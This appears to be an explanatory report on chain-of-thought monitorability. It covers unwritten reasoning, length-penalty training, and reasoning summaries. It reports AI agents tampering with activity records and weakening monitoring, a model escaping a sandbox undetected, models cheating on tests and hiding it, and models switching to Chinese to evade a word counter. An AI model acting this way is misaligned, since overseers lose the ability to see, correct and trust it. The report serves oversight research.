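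The researchers caution against extrapolating from such small models to the leading ones. They also didn't measure whether the traces reflected the models' internal computation, and a model may reason well internally while writing an invalid step. But their result does undermine the common practice of checking traces on familiar tasks and assuming they remain reliable on harder ones, even for models that had seen only valid working and had no incentive to conceal anything.

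### What models can do without writing

Reasoning traces remain informative only if models need them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) that AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Its follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

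Without writing out a solution, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. The institute's researchers estimated these times to rate the problems' difficulty.

The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do when instructed, but the institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

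OpenAI's account of how well models control their reasoning has become less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI said models' poor control was good news for monitoring because it suggested that they might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat better control, but control fell with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control.

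The November study also examined reasoning without text, which improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Better prediction is the main aim of initial training, so developers can't simply give it up to help monitors. OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and a model's control over its trace imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

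Models may also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Laboratory scores may therefore overstate or understate how much reasoning a model writes in daily use.

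### The dispute over Astra

Astra had already caused an argument before the institute published its figures. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026) explains the concern in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. With "recurrent depth", as Kahn (2026) calls it in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, a model can run its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it does more in each step and needs to write less. Reasoning that stays in this internal form is nicknamed "neuralese".

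Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. In it, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

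OpenAI's own documents settle part of the dispute. In the system card released with Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability fell on its standard tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation, which is that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

The cause is harder to establish. The 40-minute result fits the reported architecture, but better pretraining would have a similar effect, and a test of what a model can do without writing can't distinguish between the two explanations. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the decline is not limited to Astra.

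Astra's critics also have to account for how much its traces still reveal. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken monitoring of internal work, and that their reasoning was transparent in these cases. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. This is encouraging, although investigators are also most likely to discover incidents in which the reasoning is transparent.

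### Where the gaps fall

Some argue that traces are informative enough because serious misconduct takes planning, and models still need text to plan. METR's results with clues support this argument, since models wrote out the work when using a clue required it. Models also have difficulty censoring a very long trace, which supports the same argument. AISI itself considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

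The opposing argument is that traces are least complete where a monitor has no other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The reasoning is also the main clue in the hospital's approvals. Deferring to a consultant, like copying a hint or flattering a user, takes no planning, and traces have tended to leave out influences of this kind.

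Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning is also unreliable. AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complex actions. Simple misconduct seems harder to detect than complex misconduct, whether the monitor reads the model's reasoning or its actions.

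The disagreement therefore depends on how much thinking a harmful act requires compared with how much the model can do without writing it down. Traces deserve more trust for a long, intricate scheme than for a quick biased judgement. The boundary between the two shifts with each generation of models, so a scheme that needed written working when the limit on unwritten reasoning was 6 minutes may not need it when the limit is 40 minutes.

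A pharmacist therefore can't assume that the consultant's remark had no effect on the dose just because the trace omits it. Suppose the remark decides the dose in half of all cases, and appears in the trace in half of those cases and no others. Out of 100 traces, 75 omit the remark, but it decided the dose in 25 of those 75, or one in three.

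## What happens when a model is trained to think in fewer words?

A developer who wants shorter traces can lower a model's reasoning effort or train the model to be brief. Training changes the model itself, so it may alter its decisions as well as the text that explains them.

### Three ways to reward brevity

The usual methods for shortening a model's reasoning use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly competition mathematics. The model answers each problem several times, software scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The methods differ in how length affects the score.

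Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used a hard limit of L tokens:

R = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, otherwise 0

With a limit L of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 if it finishes within the limit and 0 if it runs over, so an answer of 500 tokens earns no more than one of 3,900. Hou and colleagues then lowered the limit to 3,000 and later to 2,000. On four mathematics tests, this cut the average output of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 with no loss of accuracy. The limit applies only during training, so the model could still write more than 2,000 tokens on hard problems. The larger QwQ-32B wrote about half as much as before and lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

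Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt instead. Each problem ends with an instruction to think for n tokens, where n is a random number between 100 and 4,000. The score is

R = c − 0.0003 × |n − ℓ|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the length of the output. A correct answer that overshoots its target by 500 tokens earns 0.85. So does one that falls 500 tokens short, which means that this method can also reward padding. After training, the user chooses the length.

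The third method, from *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Here ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer earns 1 + βλ, where β sets how much length matters. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. If four correct answers have 400, 600, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, their values of λ are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. The pressure to shorten continues even when all the answers are short, because the shortest correct one still earns the most.

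Suppose the infusion model uses 40 tokens to note that the weight is in doubt, and this doesn't change its answer. Under the hard limit, those tokens don't affect the reward unless they push the answer past the limit. Under the prompted target, they lower the reward by 0.012 if the output is already over its target and raise it by 0.012 if the output is well under. In a group like the one above, with 800 tokens between the shortest and longest answers, they lower the reward by about 0.05β, however short the trace already is.

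To see what their small model wrote less of, Hou and colleagues counted certain phrases per 1,000 tokens, so that the shorter output would not distort the comparison. Phrases signaling hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those signaling checking slightly rarer, and those signaling calculation slightly more common. The model also spent a smaller share of its steps on reassessing its solution and exploring alternatives.

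Those passages are where a reader would find the source of a doubt or a rejected alternative. But the counts don't show that anything valuable disappeared. In one published example, the original model repeatedly checks a simple result that the trained model checks once.

### Less predictable decisions

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compares the three methods directly. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition problems. They tested prompted targets at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and the other two methods at one setting each, for five settings per model and 15 in all.

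They measured faithfulness by normalized simulatability gain, which is how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The observers were three other language models. In six of the seven tasks, the model predicted an outcome for a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes, and the related question described a similar person. In the seventh, it chose which group a self-driving car should spare.

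The table gives the gain for each setting as a percentage. The figure in brackets is the model's consistency, the percentage of ten repeated answers that match its most common answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| Hard limit | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| Relative to the group | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
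| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the shorter text seems to explain little of the drop. On Qwen3-8B, the group reward shortened the traces by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and the gain rose. On Olmo3-7B, the traces written to a 3,000-token target were nearly three times as long as those Qwen3-8B traces, yet the gain almost halved.

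Changes in the model's consistency explain the change in the gain better than changes in length do. If a model answers yes to a question six times in ten, an observer who always predicts yes will be right 60% of the time, and that is the maximum even for an observer who reads a trace. Across the 15 settings, the change in the gain had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. In 8 of the 11 settings where the gain fell, a drop in this maximum accounted for more than half of the loss.

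On the diabetes task, for example, Olmo3-7B based its answers on glucose before training. It answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. The traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

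Such a trace may name the right factor and omit nothing. A better summary or a longer trace wouldn't help, because the change is in the model's decisions. On the ward, the same patient might get 8 mg per hour on one run and 4 mg on the next, and a pharmacist who had studied the first trace would know little about the second order. Training doesn't always have this effect. On a bank marketing task, the prompted-target method made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised the gain by around 20 points.

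Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare the trained models with the untrained originals, so some of the inconsistency could come from the extra mathematics training rather than the pressure on length. The hard limit used the same problems and barely changed consistency in two of the three models, so the extra training alone probably doesn't account for all of it.

Training did make the traces themselves less informative in one situation that matters for oversight, when a change in the question changes the model's answer. Even before training, reading a trace made the observers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate in these cases. Training lowered their accuracy by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

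In one example, the original Olmo3-7B judged that a woman with prediabetic glucose and low genetic risk did not have diabetes. In its trace, the model considered her genetic risk but set it aside and treated glucose as the main determinant. For a patient who differed only in having medium genetic risk, the model answered yes. All three observers predicted this second answer correctly when they saw only the first question and answer, but incorrectly when they also read the trace. A pharmacist faces the same kind of question when checking whether a new weight would change the dose.

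### Which influences stay visible

The same researchers measured monitorability with hint tests, in which a monitor read only the trace and judged whether an added hint had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor with g-mean-squared, which is high only when the monitor both catches affected cases and clears unaffected ones.

One set of cues tested for flattery by having the model help a user make a decision. The user's opinions appeared in a short profile or had to be inferred from messages, emails or browsing history. Traces up to 70% shorter than the originals still revealed the influence of these opinions, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. Even the shortest traces first described the user and then related the answer to the user's views.

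For the other cues, the researchers took 150 medical exam questions and added a sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, or that doctors most often made that diagnosis. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on this test, but all three trained with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B, whose score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The losses followed how much shorter the traces had become relative to the original model's. Lack of space doesn't explain them well, because Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained under the hard limit, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose a safe number of tokens once and apply it to every model.

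The cue was lost in two ways. Sometimes the model left it out, as in a question about a 15-year-old with a dangerous reaction after surgery. The correct drug was dantrolene, but the cue favoured cyproheptadine, and both versions of Qwen3-8B chose it. The original gave the cue as its reason, while the version with the 512-token target gave a clinical argument for the drug. Across all the responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the 512-token version had ignored the cue in 40% of cases, compared with 6% for the original.

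In other cases the model kept the cue but presented it as agreement with its own argument. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% under the 512-token target. One trace from Qwen3-4B contained the line "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A reader would assume the model had worked out the answer and then noticed the colleagues agreed. A search for the word "colleagues" would find this trace, but a monitor looking for the cause of the answer would probably clear it.

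Some of the trained models also followed the medical cues more often. After training with the 512-token target, the colleagues' supposed opinion made Qwen3-4B 31 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer, up from 21 before training. A hospital that used such a model would have to catch more biased answers using a less informative trace. The user's opinions, by contrast, had about the same effect as before or a smaller one.

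The task may also partly explain the flattery result. A description of the user is useful when a model is helping them decide, so the relevant facts appear early in the trace. In a medical argument, there is no similar reason to mention a colleague's opinion. Monitors did very badly on OpenAI's Scruples task, which suggests that flattery isn't always this easy to detect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test long tasks with tools, because the models they could train were too small to complete them reliably.

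### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In early 2026, two researchers found that a length penalty increased faithfulness. They trained Qwen3-4B and another small model, Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 mathematics problems. They adapted their reward from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, who gave correct answers more reward when they were short compared with the other correct answers to the same problem. The adapted version is

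R = c × (1 − α σ(z)), with z = (ℓ − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71.

The two researchers then tested the models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion, and examined the traces in which the answer switched to the hinted option. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often the hint appeared in these traces as a reason for the answer.

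Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite for their own models. Rescoring those same models showed that the disagreement came from how faithfulness was defined. Arora and Zanette had searched for words such as "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. The later test used a language model as a judge and counted a trace only if it stated that the answer depended on the hint. If a model writes down the professor's view and then writes that it will think independently, the trace passes the first test but fails the second.

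An invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Take 100 answers that switched to the hinted option, before and after training for brevity:

| What the trace contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the hint | 30 | 45 |
| A mention, but no reliance on it | 50 | 20 |
| The hint as a reason for the answer | 20 | 35 |
| **Faithful if a mention is enough** | 70 | 55 |
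| **Faithful only if the trace relies on it** | 20 | 35 |

The stricter measure seems better for oversight, because a trace is misleading if it says the model will ignore the professor and the model then chooses the professor's answer. But the looser measure is also useful, because a monitor that reads about the professor can at least consider whether the opinion mattered. In this example, training produces more traces that openly admit the professor's influence, but also more that give no clue to it.

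The researchers couldn't explain the increase. Short traces were more likely to be faithful even before training, consistent with what Chen and colleagues found at Anthropic, so the trained models might simply have been writing short traces more often. But that would explain only about 41% of the increase for the most heavily trained version of Qwen3-4B. The results also depended on where the hint appeared in the prompt.

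The difference in definitions doesn't resolve the conflict with Lewis-Lim and colleagues, whose monitor also had to judge whether the cue had influenced the answer. The type of reward may matter more. The large losses on the medical cues all came from the prompted target at its lowest setting, where the user demands a very short trace regardless of the question. The reward in the hint experiment is closer to the group reward, which caused only small losses on the medical cues. A small loss on one test is easier to reconcile with an improvement on another than a large loss would be, especially since the cues and questions were different.

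The hint experiment also revealed shortcuts. The original Qwen3-4B found the one spelling mistake in a long text 94% of the time by checking word by word. After training for brevity, it succeeded 84% of the time, and in half of its failures a reader could see from the trace that it had checked whole paragraphs at once.

In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block, but after training it often stopped copying partway through. It left out only code that needed no changes, and it completed the task when the researchers rearranged the block so that a later part needed an edit. Another model that read the traces couldn't tell when code would be missing, because the traces contained no decision to omit it. So a model can become more open about hints and still leave other decisions out of its traces.

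*Reasoning under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) found that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues. However, the models learned to reason in Chinese when they exploited flaws in their tasks. This is probably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter treats a long passage as a few words.

### When brevity conflicts with the task

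Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, offer a way to predict which rewards will damage a trace. They separate the reward for the final output, such as passing tests, from any reward for the text of the trace, such as a length penalty. The output reward shapes the model's computation, and the text reward shapes the words it writes. They assume that models start out with a strong tendency to write down the important steps of a hard problem.

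The two rewards are *in conflict* if no text that scores well can describe the computation needed for the task. They are *orthogonal* if some high-scoring text can describe it. For example, a reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal because a model can still describe a plan to cheat in capitals. The rewards are *aligned* if writing high-scoring text makes the model reason better, as when the reward is for sound logical steps.

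A length penalty can fall into either of the first two groups, depending on how much the model needs to write. In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state, while a monitor checked whether the reasoning was about coins. The model needed to record the flips to get the right answer, but the penalty left no room to write them out in full, so it switched to abbreviations. To give an invented example, "coin 3 changes from heads to tails" might become "3T". The model can still use that note, but nothing in it shows a monitor that it refers to coins rather than seats or test results. Monitorability collapsed under this penalty. It stayed high with orthogonal or aligned rewards, both in this task and in a second one about hidden weaknesses in code.

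This account fits several of the other results. A user's opinion takes one sentence to report, so a length penalty leaves room for it, and flattery stayed visible. The word-count penalty also left room for the content if the model changed its language.

The medical cues fit this account less well. The model invented a clinical argument for cyproheptadine, although writing that most doctors choose it would have been honest and shorter, and the 512-token target left space for either. The account also doesn't explain why the length penalty would make traces more open about hints. It doesn't cover inconsistent answers, because it concerns how the text relates to the computation, not how stable the decision is.

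These gaps may exist partly because the framework compares two rewards within the same training task. Lewis-Lim and colleagues and the two researchers who used hint questions trained their models on mathematics problems that didn't include a colleague's or professor's opinion. Any change in how the models handled such cues was therefore a side effect of habits learned on mathematics. A developer can use the framework to identify a training task in which the necessary reasoning won't fit, but training on a task that passes this check may still change how the model writes about other subjects.

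### Putting information back

Anwar and colleagues, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first shortened a model's reasoning and then tried to repair the damage. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than those in the other experiments, on difficult science questions. They penalized length only when the model got every answer in a group right, and then only for answers longer than the group's median. After 200 training steps, the median length of the model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, had fallen from 881 tokens to 261.

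To score the traces they used another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as a judge, following a method by Emmons and colleagues (2025). The judge gave each trace up to 4 points for *coverage*, meaning that the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and up to 4 for *legibility*, meaning that a person can follow it. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two:

M = √(coverage × legibility)

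The average combined score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. Coverage fell further, from 3.670 to 3.235, so missing reasoning steps lowered the combined score more than unclear writing did. The average for the worst of four traces per question fell from 3.639 to 3.141.

The shorter reasoning also reduced accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell by about 3 points, which fits Anwar and colleagues' description of the effect as slight. On AIME competition problems it fell much more, from 77.9% to 58.8%, so the model evidently needed some of the text it stopped writing.

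The repair rewards traces for carrying more information about the output than the prompt does alone, which is the conditional mutual information between trace and output. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because it would require going through every trace the model might write. The researchers estimate it by sampling n traces for the same prompt, each with its own output. They then ask how probable each output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after all n traces:

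r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i|x,z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i|x,z_k) )]

Here x is the prompt, z_i is a trace, o_i is the output that followed it, and |o_i| is that output's length. π is the probability the model assigns.

Suppose the model writes four traces for the infusion question. The probability of recommending 8 mg is 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the first trace earns log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, before division by length. If the probability were 0.9 after all four traces, the ratio would be 1 and the first trace would earn nothing.

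As with the pharmacy approvals, mentioning the old weight therefore adds nothing to the score if the model would recommend 8 mg either way. The score is also limited by the number of traces sampled, n. The average includes the output's own trace, so the ratio can't exceed n. With eight traces, the score before the division is at most log 8, or about 2.1, however informative the trace is.

The estimate also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a model could raise its score by starting every trace that leads to 8 mg with the word "purple" and every trace that leads to 4 mg with "green". Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in the outputs that follow a given trace to discourage such private codes. They also cap the reward for the most informative traces so that training concentrates on the less informative ones.

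Another of their experiments, on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it, shows why the penalty is useful. Without the penalty, the repair raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 54.5%, but with a false positive rate of 20.1%. Adding the penalty lowered the false positive rate to 3.9%, though the monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating. The repaired models also cheated much less often.

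The results for the compressed model depended on how far the compression had gone. The table shows how much of the lost monitorability the repair recovered and how much of the token savings remained under the looser of the two tested limits on changes in output.

| Test | Recovered after 200 steps of compression | Savings kept | Recovered after 100 steps | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 37.5% |
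| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 35.1% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |

Starting from the 200-step model, the repair recovered more than half of the loss on GPQA-Diamond and gave up only a fifth of the savings. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who needs both short traces and some oversight. The repair transferred less well to AIME, where the problems need longer reasoning. Repairing the 100-step model could recover more of the loss, but it used up most of the savings. Accuracy on AIME improved after the repair but remained well below the original level, with the repaired 200-step model reaching 64.2%.

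Compression may also have given the model more control over its trace. The original model followed 3.2% of instructions that restricted how it could reason. After 200 steps of compression, it followed 9.1%, or 6.1% after correcting for shorter traces having fewer chances to break a rule. The repair had little effect on this rate.

The recovery figures depend on the judge's scores, which seem to vary with how the judging was done. In the paper's comparison of its method with a simpler version, the repaired 200-step model scores 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond instead of 3.657. The uncompressed model with the same extra training also scores lower, at 3.662 instead of 3.844, which suggests that something about the judging had changed. The shift is about as large as the whole improvement from the repair. Comparisons made under the same conditions may still be sound, but comparisons between scores from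 different sets of tests mean little.

The judge's score also doesn't measure whether a complete and readable argument produced the answer. It doesn't measure how many problems a monitor would catch either, because the compression experiment planted no cues or misconduct for a monitor to find.

Anwar and colleagues ran one check on GPQA-Diamond that needs no judge of the reasoning. They cut each trace at successive points, let the model finish from there many times, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such passages appeared in 41.9% of the original model's traces, 37.4% of the compressed model's, and 41.9% of the repaired model's. The pattern agrees with the judge's scores, but with only 198 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

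## What does a summary of the reasoning leave out?

Unlike training for brevity, summarising doesn't change the model that makes the decision, because a second model writes the summary from reasoning the first has already produced. The infusion model would recommend the same dose whether its summary was good, bad or missing. The summary affects only what a reader such as the pharmacist can learn about how the model reached that dose.

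### What outside users receive

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI withhold raw reasoning from outside users and offer summaries instead. Anthropic never shows the summary to the model that did the reasoning, and the summary can start to arrive before that model has finished. According to the company's documentation, summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. A newer beta setting returns only the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls. Customers can't reliably get the internal reasoning by asking Claude to include it in the answer, because several recent models may refuse.

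Anthropic used to be more open about its models' reasoning. According to *extended thinking*, an older page of its documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and in the rare cases where customers needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, they could contact the sales team.

OpenAI tells developers in *Reasoning models* that they may have to verify their organisation before they can receive summaries. Some models offer a concise summary and others a detailed one. The page's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". Readers can easily mistake such a summary for the model's own reasoning because it is written in the first person.

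Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, describes a similar arrangement. Developers who ask for a summary get it either all at once or in parts as the model reasons. Google suggests studying the summary when a model gives an unexpected answer.

Sometimes the developer receives no summary at all. Google's Japanese documentation page *Gemini の思考* says the summary of a block of reasoning may be empty or absent, for example when the block contains an image. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed that o3 sometimes omits the summary, particularly when it has access to tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced empty summaries on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A researcher who scored an empty summary as the model's failure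 to admit something would be mistaking a gap in the service for the model's behavior.

### What a missing admission means

Outside researchers who run a hint test on a commercial model can check only the summary for a mention of the hint. If there is none, the model may never have mentioned the hint in its reasoning, or the summariser may have left it out.

Suppose the consultant's remark changes the infusion model's answer in 100 cases, and the model mentions the remark in 60 of those traces. The summariser keeps 70% of the mentions. With m for the share of traces that mention the remark, k for the share of mentions that the summariser keeps, and s for the share of summaries that mention it,

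s = m × k = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The researcher sees only that 42% of the summaries mention the remark. The model could have mentioned it in 42% of its traces and the summariser kept every mention, or the model could have mentioned it in 84% and the summariser dropped half.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. If another developer's model mentioned the remark in only half of its traces, but its summariser kept 90% of the mentions, the model would score 45% and look more open than the first model. A trend over time could also mislead, because a developer might have changed the summariser between two tests.

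If the summariser doesn't invent mentions of the remark, at least 42% of the traces must contain one. An outsider can therefore use summaries to show that a model often wrote about the remark, but not that it rarely did.

The value of k also need not be the same for every kind of content. The key ideas of a dose calculation are the weight and the rate, and a summariser could easily treat the consultant's preference as an aside, even when that preference decided the answer.

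Researchers might instead ask the model to reason in its visible answer. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* found that this is a poor substitute for hidden reasoning, because models that knew someone was monitoring them concealed covert behaviour better in their visible reasoning than in their hidden reasoning.

METR had to work with summaries for one of the models it tested. In results that METR published in January 2026, monitors caught GPT-5 pursuing a hidden side task 52% of the time on average without its reasoning and 80% of the time with its full reasoning. Summarised reasoning helped less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which monitors already caught often. (The post's opening puts the gain for GPT-5 at more than 50 percentage points, but the two rates differ by 28.)

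METR had raw traces from GPT-5 through a collaboration with OpenAI, but only summaries from Claude, which it scored as they were. It said the gain may have been smaller for Claude because the reasoning was summarised or because monitors had less room to improve. METR also warned against comparing the two models directly, since the mix of runs it could score was different for each. The effect of the summaries therefore remains unknown.

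### How much careful shortening can keep

In a better-controlled test, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (*OwlSight*, October 2026) shortened traces and measured how well a monitor could still read them. Their monitor, also called OwlSight, is a small language model trained to look for whatever behaviour the user describes. The user can ask a specific question, such as whether an expert's claimed preference for option B pushed the model towards B, or a general one, such as whether outside pressure swayed the model. OwlSight receives the task and the trace but not the final answer.

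Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shortened each trace by a randomly varying amount. The researchers told it to remove redundant explanation and keep the answer, the facts, the numerical limits and the steps the answer depended on. They then checked that the answer and the key steps had survived. They kept everything else the same, including the score at which the monitor raised a flag.

The table shows the results as g-mean-squared multiplied by 100, so a coin toss would score 25.

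| Behaviour | Specific question: original | Specific question: compressed | General question: original | General question: compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 83.9 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Privacy leaks | 76.0 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| Jailbreaks (getting round safety rules) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Sandbagging | 96.9 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Use of a given skill | 78.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
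| Sycophancy (deferring to others' views) | 74.7 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Hallucination | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| Following instructions | 38.6 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 38.3 |
| Deception | 39.8 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 38.5 | 39.5 |

The sabotage and privacy categories lost the most. Yan and colleagues suggest that evidence in these categories may depend on the detailed structure of the reasoning. In privacy cases, the evidence may also be a small detail, such as an email address, that adds nothing to the surrounding argument.

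The steady scores at the bottom of the table are weak evidence that compression is harmless. On the specific questions about reward hacking, the monitor did much worse than chance even with the original traces, so its scores had little room to fall.

Yan and colleagues also report averages over eleven categories, which fell from 69.6 to 65.5 for specific questions and from 66.8 to 60.8 for general ones. Scores in the ten categories in the table fell by only about 2.6 and 1.3 points on average. The eleventh category, which is missing from the detailed results, concerns which method of reasoning the model used. For the general questions to average 60.8, its score would have to fall from 65.9 to about 28 after compression. This suggests that the largest loss was in recognising how the model had reasoned. The inference is rough, because the same arithmetic gives no loss on the specific questions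 and some of the original scores differ between the paper's two sets of results.

The test's design favoured compression, because the rewriting model was told to preserve the steps that mattered and the researchers checked that it had. An ordinary summary is not checked this way, so these results show what careful shortening can keep rather than what users normally receive. Even careful shortening might drop the infusion model's doubt about the weight, because 8 mg per hour follows from the arithmetic whether or not the summary mentions the age of the record.

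Yan and colleagues ran a second test in which the rewriting model replaced telltale phrases with neutral ones but kept the meaning. Compression had barely changed the sycophancy score, but this rewording lowered it from 74.7 to 34.0 on specific questions and to 28.9 on general ones, so wording mattered much more than length for this behaviour. A summariser isn't told to hide anything, but it does paraphrase. If "the consultant wants 8 mg, so I'll go with that" becomes "8 mg is in line with clinical preference", the summary still refers to the consultant's view but no longer shows that the model chose the dose because of it.

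Summarising can also help a monitor. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that groups agents' actions by similarity to bring unusual behaviour to a reviewer's attention. In one set of coding records, the first confirmed problem was thirty-first on the reviewer's list when the system used the raw text of the actions, and third when it used summaries. In two other sets, using summaries moved the first confirmed problem from third to first and from eighth to third. Raw text probably does worse because it is full of task-specific vocabulary, which hides similarities in what the agents were trying to do.

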